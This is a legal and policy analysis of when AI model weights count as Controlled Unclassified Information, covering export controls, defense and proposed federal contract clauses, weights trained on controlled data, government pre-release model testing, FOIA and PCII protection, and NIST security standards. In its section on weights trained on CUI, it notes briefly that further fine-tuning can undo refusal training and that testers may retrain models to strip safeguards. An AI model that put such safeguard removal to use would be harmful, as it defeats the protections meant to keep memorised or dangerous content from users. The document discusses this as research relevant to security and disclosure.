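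Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, alleging that losing access had hurt its business. HSF Kramer also cites a Politico report of 18 June headlined "Trump's Anthropic Restrictions May Be Illegal". Now that Commerce has lifted the controls, the courts may never rule on whether it had the power to impose them.

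The order was also in some tension with Executive Order 14409, which the President had signed ten days earlier. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, and it expressly created no mandatory licensing.

The June restriction would have been a poor authority for designating model weights as CUI, even while it was in force. Officials could have argued that BIS sent the letter under a regulation, but a general power to send letters is probably too broad to count as authority for CUI. An agency with its own copy of Mythos 5 would have done better to look for a law on trade secrets.

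### One file in two places

If Commerce restored 4E091, the weights of a lab's newest model might well be subject to export control. The copy on the lab's own servers would still not be CUI, because an export classification limits where the lab may send the weights but does not create a link to the government.

Export law restricts transfers to foreign persons, whoever holds the item. The CUI category governs how agencies, and people who hold information for them, handle that information. The Department of Energy's *Export-Controlled Information* is likewise limited to the government's own information. It defines the term as certain unclassified "Government information" that the department is responsible for and that needs a licence or other authorisation to export.

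Universities handle export controls and CUI separately. AAU's *Current Security Control Regimes* lists them as separate regimes under different agencies. Stony Brook University's *Export-Controlled Information* tells researchers that the requirements are distinct and that information may fall under one or both.

The Export Controlled category expressly includes licence applications. If a company applied to export its weights, it would have to describe the model to BIS, and BIS would handle its copy of the application as CUI. On the better reading of Part 2002, the company's own copy would remain an ordinary business record.

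The same would be true of the weights themselves if an agency obtained a copy while export controls applied. Defense Department staff would have to add a distribution statement and a warning that cites the export laws and their criminal penalties to their copy, but the lab would not have to do any of this to its original.

A company sometimes has to follow both the export rules and the CUI rules, for instance when an agency gives a contractor export-controlled weights under a contract that requires CUI protection. The contractor would have to store the file on a secure server even if it had an export licence, and it would still need any licence the export rules require before letting a foreign engineer open the file.

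### What export rules require at home

The main duty of a lab that keeps export-controlled weights in the United States is not to release them to foreign persons without any required licence. This could be demanding because foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields, according to Just Security. Civil liability for export violations is also strict, so a company can be liable for an unintended release.

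Organisations with controlled technology usually deal with this through a technology control plan. Just Security suggests that AI labs adopt such plans for their internal models, because the models' answers might give foreign staff controlled information. A plan would include staff screening, logs of how people use the models, digital and physical security, training and regular audits. The same measures would suit weights, and most would also make the weights harder to steal.

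The export rules set no general minimum standard for protecting a file on a domestic server. They do not require a lab to mark its weights or meet NIST SP 800-171, both of which a CUI contract would require. A lab could keep controlled weights on a poorly secured computer that only Americans use without breaking an export rule, unless a foreign person obtained them. If an American employee gave a copy to an American competitor, that might be trade secret theft, but it would not be an export.

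It is less clear whether a developer would be liable if foreign hackers stole its weights. Just Security argues that a developer is not automatically excused when a user tricks its model into producing controlled information. That argument may not extend to a break-in, because the developer in that example chose to give the user access. The risk of liability might still persuade a lab to spend more on security, but the lab would have to decide for itself how much was enough.

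The AI Diffusion Rule would have left much of this gap open. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe its security conditions for the most advanced weights as applying to storage outside the United States, so a lab that kept its weights in an American data centre would apparently have had no new duty to protect them.

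## When do weights made with government money or data become CUI?

Weights that an agency trains, or that a company trains for an agency, can be CUI because they have the required link to the government, which private weights lack. They must also fall under a Registry category backed by legal authority, so government money alone is not enough. When a company adapts its commercial model for an agency, usually only the adaptation can qualify. Buying access to a model does not make its weights CUI. The least settled case is a model trained on CUI, because its weights can contain the controlled text itself and there appears to be no official rule on how to treat them.

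### A model the government trains

Suppose an Army research office trains a model on its own computers to predict when helicopter parts will fail. Agency employees created the weights and the agency holds them, which fully establishes the link to the government. A weights file also fits Part 2002's broad definition of a document, which in the eCFR text includes "other data compilations from which information can be obtained". The regulation separately defines "working papers" as material that someone expects to revise before finishing a product. Intermediate versions saved during training fit that definition fairly well, so being unfinished probably doesn't exempt them from the CUI program.

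Private contractors or universities run most national laboratories for the Department of Energy, so the staff of those laboratories are not federal employees. But when they train a model as part of the work the department pays them to do, they create the weights "for or on behalf of the Government", and the result is the same. The result could differ for a model that a laboratory trains for a private client.

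Finding an authority is harder. The Army's model has a military application, so it would probably be Controlled Technical Information if the department limits who may receive it. A model that forecasts rainfall from public satellite data probably matches no category, however much it cost. Agencies may not control unclassified information outside the CUI program. If an agency trained an unclassified model and then found it dangerous, it would have to find a category that fits, classify the weights if they met the standard for classification, or leave them uncontrolled.

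### A model a company delivers

If an agency hires a company to train a model and deliver the weights, the company creates the weights for the government. They have the necessary link to the government from the start of the work, so they can be CUI while still on the company's servers. Ownership matters little because the definition depends on who creates or holds the information and for whom, so a contractor can own a file that it has to protect as CUI.

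A university might use a federal grant to study training methods and produce a set of weights mainly for its own research, rather than as a product the government ordered. Part 2002's definition of records includes items that a grantee creates if they are "subject to the sponsoring agency's control" under the grant. This suggests that an agency's rights over the weights matter more than the source of the money. A pending contract rule would settle some of these cases because, according to Cassidy and colleagues, its definition of CUI would exclude federally funded basic and applied research at specified academic institutions.

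As with the government's own models, some deliverables will match no category, and security terms in the contract would not make them CUI.

### A commercial model adapted for an agency

Companies often adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. One common method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, that the computer loads alongside them. Another method changes the original weights and produces a new file of the same size.

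The answer is fairly clear for an adapter. While the company holds both the adapter and the base model, only the adapter can be CUI, because the company made it for the agency. It made the base model for its customers in general, usually before the contract existed.

Adjusting the original weights makes it harder to separate what is controlled, because the new file mixes the company's product with the agency's work. An official can mark a single paragraph or table in an ordinary document as controlled. Weights have no comparable sections to mark, and the effects of fine-tuning may be spread across billions of numbers. In practice, the company would have to treat the whole adapted file as CUI if any of it qualified. The same applies when an engineer has merged an adapter into the base model.

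The company's unmodified weights would stay outside the CUI program. Similarly, if an agency writes confidential notes in its copy of a published manual, that copy is controlled, but the publisher can keep selling other copies.

The adaptation also has to fall within a CUI category. Fine-tuning a model to help design missile parts probably creates CUI, but fine-tuning it to write letters in an agency's house style probably doesn't.

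### Access to a commercial model

When an agency buys access to a hosted model, the weights remain private, though officials' prompts and files, and some of the answers, may be CUI. The lab can end up storing that CUI without planning to. Precision Federal's *CUI Handling for Federal AI*, a vendor's guide, warns that a log recording full prompts becomes a store of CUI once users put CUI in their prompts. So a lab may need to secure its systems to federal standards even if the model isn't CUI. The model's status changes if the lab starts training on the prompts.

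### How a defense contract identifies CUI

A company's duties depend on its contract. The Defense Department's longstanding standard clause is number 252.204-7012 in its supplement to the federal purchasing rules, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). *Class Deviation* (2026), a July memorandum from the Department of War (a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025), requires contracting officers to include the clause in all contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf items.

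The clause protects "covered defense information". This means Controlled Technical Information, or anything else described in the CUI Registry, that needs controls under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. When the department settled this definition, it explained in the Federal Register (2016) that it includes every category of CUI. The information must also have a connection to the contract, which can arise in two ways:

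- The department provides the information to the contractor and marks it or identifies it in the contract.
- The contractor collects, develops, receives, transmits, uses or stores the information "in support of the performance of the contract".

Weights that a company trains as a deliverable are information it "develops" in support of the contract. The clause doesn't require anyone to have marked such information, so a contractor that trains a targeting model can't wait for an official to label the weights.

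The word "uses" is more troublesome. When a lab runs its own commercial model to carry out a defense contract, its private weights probably don't become covered defense information, but there is an argument that they do. The lab is using the weights in support of the contract, and the Registry's category for proprietary business information describes them well. However, the clause also requires that some law, regulation or policy call for controls on the information. The authorities behind the proprietary category mostly concern what agencies do with companies' secrets, and they don't order a company to control its own.

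Even so, the clause can protect private weights by accident. Its security requirements apply to any unclassified contractor system that handles covered defense information. The contractor must secure such a system under NIST SP 800-171, or under a separate cloud clause if the system is a cloud service the contractor runs on the government's behalf. If a lab processes controlled prompts on the same machines that hold its weights, it has to secure those machines, which also protects the weights even though they are not CUI.

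### The rule proposed for every agency

Civilian agencies have no common clause yet, though some have written their own, such as the Department of Homeland Security's *Safeguarding of Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). The government-wide rule that would supply a common clause first appeared in January 2025, as the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council published a revised version on 23 June 2026, at 91 FR 37550.

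Under both versions, the agency fills in a standard form for each contract to show whether the contractor will handle CUI and what kind. Under the revision, contractors would have to safeguard CUI only if the form identifies it, with an exception for information they suspect is CUI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Last Call* (2026). An agency that commissions a model should therefore list the weights on the form. If it lists only the training data, the company has to work out for itself whether the weights are also CUI.

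The revision relaxes the proposed rules for unmarked CUI. In January 2025, the Council proposed that contractors report it within eight hours, and a separate clause would have required this even in contracts where the form said there was no CUI. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment* (2026) notes that the revision deletes that clause. Contractors would still have to report unmarked CUI in contracts that do involve CUI, but they would have 72 hours, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). They would have to protect the information as CUI until the contracting officer decided.

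Sellers still dislike this. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, argues in its *Comments on FAR Part 40 (FAR Case 2026-001), 91 FR 37550* (2026) that agencies alone should be responsible for marking CUI properly. Its members would benefit from that, but the complaint has some force for model weights. Even officials who have studied the CUI rules for years would struggle to say whether a fine-tuned model qualifies, so a software engineer with a three-day deadline is unlikely to do better.

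A contractor that gives its own information to the government, for example in a bid, would have to identify it so that the agency can decide how to protect it.

The revision excludes information that a contractor keeps in its own systems and that did not come from an agency. This helps labs with private weights, but it may go too far. Suppose a company trains a model for an agency, using its own servers and data. Until delivery, the weights seem to fit the exclusion, since they are in the company's systems and did not come from an agency. But the main definition expressly covers information that a contractor creates for the government. The Council could remove the conflict by limiting the exclusion to information the contractor did not create for an agency.

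Another provision may matter more to AI companies than any of these. Contractors could not use data the government gives them for their "own purposes", whether or not it carries a CUI marking, unless the data is public or they lawfully got it from someone else. Training a commercial model on an agency's documents looks like a clear breach. The Coalition objects that "own purposes" is broad enough to cover lawful activities and that the data rights terms in each contract should govern instead. One advantage of a general ban is that it applies even when an agency has forgotten to mark its files or negotiate terms about training.

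None of this is binding yet. The comment period closed on 23 July 2026. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) reports that on 18 September the Council proposed a second set of rules, on other parts of the purchasing regulation, and that a last set is still to come. No final CUI rule appears to have followed by December.

### Agreements outside the purchasing rules

Some of the government's most important AI agreements may not include these clauses. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop prototypes of AI for national security. It made awards of this kind under a power that Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The resulting agreements, called "other transactions", are not procurement contracts, and most purchasing rules do not apply to them.

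Under the July 2026 memorandum, officers must insert clause 252.204-7012 in "solicitations and contracts". A prototype agreement is neither an ordinary solicitation nor an ordinary contract, so the clause doesn't apply automatically, but the company and the department can agree to include it or a similar one. For example, Textron Systems' *Tailored FAR and DFARS Clauses Incorporated Into Agreement* adapts a standard defense clause that bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about the work. Whether a particular AI award has such terms depends on what the two sides negotiated.

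The missing clause would not change whether weights are CUI. A model that a lab trains for the department under a prototype agreement has the same link to the government as one it trains under a contract. But the lab might have no enforceable duty to protect the weights, because Part 2002 binds outsiders only through agreements.

Part 2002 pushes agencies to close this gap by saying that they should put CUI terms in a written agreement "whenever feasible" when they share CUI with outsiders. That should cover documents the department gives a lab. It helps less with weights the lab creates itself, because the department has not shared anything, and a negotiator could easily overlook those weights.

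### Weights trained on CUI

Weights can also become CUI when a model is trained on CUI, because they may take their category from the data. For example, if a contractor fine-tunes a model on tax returns and its weights contain information from the returns, the weights contain tax information. The strict rules of tax law then apply, even if the model doesn't resemble a trade secret or a weapon design.

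So the legal question is whether the weights contain the information. Part 2002 counts "re-using" CUI as a form of handling it, and defines re-use as "incorporating, restating, or paraphrasing" the information in a newly created document. An official who copies a paragraph from a controlled report into a new memo plainly re-uses CUI. Training is harder to fit to this definition, because it repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting the text, and the resulting file has no passage that a person could point to.

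The same dispute arises in copyright cases, where authors describe models as copying machines and technology companies reply that the weights hold only statistical patterns. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that both descriptions are too simple. They tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They drew half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular and obscure titles.

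The researchers took passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each book, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability, p, that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

The product of the 50 probabilities, p, is tiny unless every one of them is close to 100%. If the model gave each correct token a 90% probability, p would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted when p was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. That requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.

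On this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but the amount varied widely between books. The model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first *Harry Potter* book, passages with a p of at least 1% covered 91% of the text, and those with a p of at least 50% covered 43%. The researchers also got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from its opening words alone. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author sued Meta, coverage was below 0.4% in every model.

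A good model might guess the next words of a novel without having memorised it, so the researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. They found only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only famous passages that appear all over the internet, such as verses from the King James Bible. These results are strong evidence that the extracted text was stored in the weights.

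If a model can reproduce the text of a controlled report, its weights incorporate the report in any ordinary sense of the word. The experiment does not support a rule that training always has this effect, because most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books.

### From novels to agency files

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, reconstructed *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, using models from the Llama 3 70B family. They found that they could extract more from popular books, which probably appear many times in the training data. A model would probably memorise less of an inspection report that appears once among trillions of words. But a contractor that fine-tunes a model for an agency may train it on the same few thousand documents several times, which could increase memorisation in a similar way. These experiments did not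 use government records, so it is hard to say how much a typical agency model would memorise.

A legal difference also makes the problem worse for CUI. Testing for exact matches makes sense for copyright, which protects an author's wording, but CUI rules protect information, and the definition of re-use includes paraphrase. A test for exact wording would miss a model that can paraphrase a controlled report's description of where a dam is weakest but can't reproduce any of the report's sentences.

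Training a model to refuse to recite its training data doesn't solve the problem, because the memorised text remains in the weights and anyone who holds the file can train the model further. Ma and colleagues confirmed that further fine-tuning can undo such safeguards in Llama 3.1, and traced the effect to changes in a tiny fraction of the weights.

### Official guidance

Neither ISOO nor the Defense Department appears to have published a rule on whether training on CUI makes the weights CUI. ISOO's March 2026 notice, *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI*, defines a "closed" AI system as one whose behaviour stays fixed after deployment unless its developers or administrators change it. This definition may help an agency judge whether a product will learn from what its staff type, but it doesn't settle whether a closed system's weights are CUI if the developer trained it on CUI before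 deployment.

Material based on CUI counts as CUI only if it contains controlled information, and some fine-tuned models may contain none. For instance, a contractor might use controlled reports only to teach a model to sort documents by subject. Precision Federal takes the strictest view, saying that a model fine-tuned on CUI "is now a CUI artifact" and that nobody may move it to an ordinary commercial service, but this overstates the law.

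Treating weights trained on CUI as CUI is a sensible working rule. Nobody can yet prove that a large model has kept nothing from its training data, and a company that guesses wrong may disclose the data to every customer. Executive Order 13556 bars designating information as CUI when there is significant doubt, but that provision fits cases where officials are unsure whether the information deserves control at all. Here the training documents are already CUI, and the only doubt is whether the weights contain them.

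The most awkward case would arise if a lab trained its main commercial model on an agency's CUI, perhaps by using customers' prompts in the next training run. The exclusion for private information might not protect those weights, because some of what they contain came from an agency. The lab could not remove the controlled part from the file, so the agency could argue that the whole file was CUI, even though it had never ordered the model or held a copy. The lab would probably have to return to a version that predates the controlled data, or retrain the model without it.

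## What happens when a company gives its weights to the government?

If a company gives an agency a copy of its private weights, the agency's copy will usually be CUI, while the company's original remains an ordinary business file. This became a practical matter in June 2026, when President Trump's Executive Order 14409 invited AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Public sources show that the government has gained access to models, but not that any company has delivered its weights.

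### One file, two sets of rules

Suppose a lab copies the weights of an unreleased model onto a drive and delivers it to a federal testing office. The copy now has the required link to the government. It also fits the Registry's category for proprietary business information because the lab has kept the weights secret. The office still has to find a legal authority for controlling the copy.

The most likely authority is the Trade Secrets Act (18 USC 1905), which forbids federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work unless the law authorises it. An employee who breaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The office would have to check that the Registry cites this act, or another suitable law, for the kind of submission it has received. Executive Order 14409 might also count as a government-wide policy that requires protection, but ISOO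 would have to list it first.

The office can't rely on the Freedom of Information Act, even though it lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public. Section 2002.44 of Part 2002 bars agencies from citing the act as an authority for controlling CUI.

Once the office designates its copy, the CUI rules on marking, storage and sharing apply to it. The better reading of the exclusion for private information is that the rules don't apply to the lab's original, so its engineers can move it to another server, show it to an investor or publish it without asking the office. If the lab publishes the weights, the office should decontrol its copy.

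The office might also send the lab a report on the model's weaknesses, or a version of the model that officials had trained further to see how dangerous it could become. Either could be CUI even on the lab's own computers, because it came from an agency. The lab would then need to keep that material separate from its commercial files, and its agreement with the office would set out how.

CUI status limits sharing within the government less than a lab might expect. Part 2002 encourages agencies to share CUI with anyone who has a lawful government purpose, and another agency might have one. The testing office can add a marking that limits the file to federal employees or to a list of named people, but a cautious lab would want the office to promise this in writing before delivering the weights.

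### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a test for advanced models and a system for examining them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work.

The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures how capable a model is at cyber operations and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers may learn the results "as appropriate".

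A developer can't opt out of this assessment. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned that the NSA uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). But the label doesn't affect whether weights are CUI, because it records a judgement about what the model can do, and the NSA could make that judgement without ever holding the weights.

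The system for examining models is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing. A developer can ask whether a model in development would be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's site, WSGR Data Advisor.

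The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on several subjects:

- **Confidentiality and nondisclosure** limit whom officials may tell about the model.
- **Cybersecurity** covers protection against outside attackers.
- **Insider risk** concerns people who already have permission to use the model and might steal or leak it.
- **Intellectual property and use** determine what the government may do with the model apart from testing it.

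The order doesn't define any of these requirements. The terms on use may matter most to a developer, since the NSA both assesses models and conducts cyber operations. The uniform CUI rules would not stop the agency from using a model for another lawful purpose after the test, but an agreement could.

A month before the order, Ball and Frazier proposed a similar voluntary testing period in *Kicking the Tires* (2026). They warned that labs might conclude that cooperation "invites leakage rather than partnership" unless officials handled shared information carefully. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

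### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished but declined to describe it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit to obtain the text, quotes the official as saying that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. The next day, officials presented the framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. The companies had commented on a draft, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that they could not scan or photograph the final version and were mostly relying on memory.

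Most of what the public knows therefore comes from anonymous accounts of that meeting. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the models would be in "high-security environments", with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

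The framework excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed news of the exclusion to three people familiar with the policy. *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (Nextgov, 2026) reported that the White House told major developers the same thing. The exclusion may not last, because *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the August meeting said they were considering adding open-weight models.

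It makes some sense to treat open and closed models differently for confidentiality, because an agency has no reason to guard a file that anyone can download. Before release, though, an open model's weights are as secret as a closed model's. If a developer gave an agency an early copy, that copy could be CUI until release.

Attempts to obtain the framework have failed so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), citing the government's index of 30 October, reported that the government withheld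 all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

The government cited three exemptions for that document. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged material such as internal deliberations. The use of Exemption 1 is surprising because the official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps only part of the document is classified, or someone classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow even after a request arrives.

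No official release appears to have followed by December 2026, so it is unknown whether the framework mentions CUI or specifies what happens to a model when the 30 days end.

### Access or a copy of the weights?

The order provides for "access" to models and never mentions weights. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could cover several arrangements. The agency could use a service that the company controls, or run a version of the model inside a government environment. Only the second might give the government a copy of the weights.

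Some descriptions of the program suggest that developers deliver the model itself. WSGR Data Advisor wrote that the 30-day window puts "a pre-release copy" in the government's hands, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, wrote that developers can "hand" a model to the government. Neither is strong evidence. WSGR, a law firm, was interpreting the order in June, before the framework existed, and its description goes further than the order's text. People also sometimes say they are handing over a model when they mean giving someone an account on a server.

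The reported storage terms are also ambiguous, because Axios did not specify whose high-security environment would hold the models. Nolan took the limits on employees to mean that a company's own staff would have less access to their model during the review. If that reading is right, the environment might well belong to the company, and the framework would set security terms for weights that never leave the company. Those terms could be valuable, but they wouldn't make the weights CUI.

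There is better evidence that the government gets access to running models. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would "receive access to major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute in June. This suggests that they were using a service outside their control, since a copy on the agency's own computers could have kept running. As of late August, it was unclear whether the new program was fully operating or whether companies had begun to provide models through it.

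Still, the government has good reasons to want a copy in some cases. The order makes the benchmarking process classified. Officials can't send classified test questions to an ordinary commercial server, so they need the model in an environment approved for classified information. Testers may also want to retrain a model to remove its safeguards, as a thief could, and this is much easier with the weights.

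The government would not always possess a copy kept in an approved environment. If the NSA runs the computers, it has the file. If a cloud company runs them for the agency, that company may hold the weights on the agency's behalf, which has the same effect for CUI. But if the lab rents the secure environment and gives officials only a way to send prompts, the weights are probably still private. A lab could also deliver encrypted weights on hardware that runs the model without revealing them. Officials would then have the file in their building but could not read it. Part 2002 doesn't define "possesses", so it is unclear whether this would count as possession.

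Testing can produce CUI even if the company never hands over the weights. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The agency would then hold any written answers. Many would be trade secrets, and they might also help a competitor or foreign intelligence service build a similar model.

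### Protection against disclosure

Once a company delivers weights to an agency, a journalist or competitor could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. The act covers records that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. If the company hosts the model instead, the agency has no weights to release. If the agency holds a copy, the government could argue that strict terms on use and return leave the company in control, but it probably wouldn't need that argument to withhold the weights.

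Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that comes from outside the government and is "privileged or confidential". In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is "confidential" at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The weights of a closed model meet the first condition, and the nondisclosure terms that the order requires would meet the second.

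In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions permit agencies to withhold information but do not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act, however, forbids disclosure unless another law authorises it. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act cover much of the same material, so an official who finds that the exemption applies usually must withhold the information.

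Under section 2002.44, a CUI marking doesn't determine whether an agency must release weights under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 would still protect the weights if an office forgot to mark its copy, and mistakenly marking published weights would not justify refusing a request for them.

The company also gets a chance to object. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, generally requires agencies to notify the submitter before releasing confidential commercial information. If the agency decides to release it anyway, the company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. The Supreme Court allowed that kind of suit in *Chrysler*, although it also held that the Trade Secrets Act itself gives companies no right to sue.

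These protections work well against a deliberate official release but less well against theft. The Trade Secrets Act sets no computer security standard for protecting the file from hackers. Treating the copy as CUI has the practical benefit of adding security requirements. The act also mostly covers federal officers and employees, so it might not apply to a contractor's engineer who leaked the weights, though other criminal laws could. A lab should therefore ask whether contractors will take part in the testing and what agreements they have signed.

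### Could weights be Protected Critical Infrastructure Information?

In the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, Congress created a scheme for companies that volunteer sensitive information to the government. Many power companies, banks and water utilities are private, and they were reluctant to tell the government about their weaknesses if the details might become public or be used in court. CISA now runs the scheme, and information that it accepts becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), a form of CUI Specified.

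The scheme offers more protection than the Trade Secrets Act. PCII is exempt from disclosure under both the federal act and state public records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither agencies nor private parties may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials generally may use it only for purposes related to the security of critical infrastructure, with exceptions for criminal cases and for Congress. The restrictions apply to the government's copy and to people who receive it through the scheme, so the company can still use its own records as it likes.

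To get protection under the act, a lab would have to submit the information voluntarily to Homeland Security and include a statement that it expects that protection. The information must not customarily be public, and it must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of the systems that support it. The act's examples include threatened attacks, vulnerability assessments and recovery plans.

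Under the 2002 act, a submission is voluntary if the department has not used legal power to compel it, so pressure from the government probably wouldn't make one involuntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, since Commerce had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and other companies would have noticed. That is a reasonable political judgement, but the act's test is narrower. The June order restricted exports and did not demand a copy of anything, so a lab that later gave CISA a model out of caution would probably still pass.

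A bigger obstacle is that weights, though secret, aren't ordinarily information about the security of a power grid or a bank. A lab might argue that a model with advanced hacking skills relates to "potential" attacks on infrastructure. But that reading would extend the scheme to almost any hacking tool, and Congress was mainly concerned with what companies know about threats and weaknesses.

The lab could argue instead that its own data centres are critical infrastructure, since the government counts information technology among the critical sectors. An audit of how well those data centres could resist an attack might then qualify for protection. The weights are a weaker case because they reveal little about the defences, even though they are what an attacker would be trying to steal. The lab could point out that the act's definition of a protected system includes data stored in it, but the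 scheme protects only information related to the system's security, not everything the system contains.

A lab could still try to submit its weights as PCII, because CISA's rules presume that a properly labelled submission qualifies until the program's manager decides otherwise. The government might resist, because PCII status could make it hard for the NSA to use the model for anything beyond protecting infrastructure, and the June directives also encourage agencies to use advanced models.

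The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) scheme suits a model's findings much better than its weights. If a lab's model discovers a way to shut down a common type of water pump controller, a report of the flaw describes a specific weakness in critical infrastructure, and a company that voluntarily submits it to CISA could seek PCII protection. To protect the weights, the lab would normally have to rely on trade secret law and whatever terms it had negotiated.

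## How well would CUI rules protect model weights?

CUI rules would give model weights basic security that outsiders can check, but not enough to stop a well-resourced foreign state. The rules also tie access to a "lawful Government purpose", which would suit a commercial model badly. Both problems already affect weights that qualify as CUI, such as a model that a contractor trains for an agency. They would matter far more if the government found a way to designate a lab's private weights as CUI.

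### The security floor

Agencies rate information as low, moderate or high according to how much harm its disclosure would do. Part 2002 sets moderate as the minimum for CUI Basic. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) explains that exposure of moderate-impact data could have significant consequences but "not catastrophic damage". Many people who want federal controls on weights fear catastrophic damage, so the default rating is meant for information whose disclosure would do less harm than they fear.

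When CUI is on a company's own systems, the agency must normally use NIST SP 800-171 to set the security requirements. Under the eCFR text, agencies can't require companies to protect these systems in the same way as the government's own. An agency can get more than moderate protection for CUI Basic only if the company agrees to it, and section 2002.22 bars agencies from adding handling requirements that the CUI program doesn't permit. A lab that wants a contract might accept a higher level, and it is also free to do more than the agency asks.

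NIST SP 800-171 is meant to keep CUI confidential on ordinary company networks. It covers managing accounts and equipment, training staff, monitoring systems and responding to break-ins. A company that meets the standard should keep out many ordinary intruders and notice some of those who get in. Because the standard is mainly about confidentiality, it offers less protection against someone who secretly alters a model's weights without copying them.

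Federal rules, in force or proposed, refer to three editions of the standard, none of which has requirements written for model weights. Part 2002 still incorporates the June 2015 edition, with updates to January 2016, and the National Archives must publish a notice before it can enforce another. Defense contractors report on whether they meet the 110 requirements of Revision 2. The government-wide contract rule proposed in June 2026 would use Revision 3, which dates from May 2024. According to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), Revision 3 has 17 groups of requirements, up from 14 in Revision 2, and adds requirements on subjects such as software inventories. A lab with both military and civilian customers could have to meet two editions at once.

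### Defending against a foreign state

NIST has a stricter supplement to SP 800-171, called SP 800-172. In *Big Changes Coming for Government Contractors*, Leiter, Sullivan and Rechden describe the defense certification level based on SP 800-172 as protection against "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled attackers, often working for governments, who enter a network and stay unnoticed. The existence of the supplement suggests that SP 800-171 alone is not enough against them.

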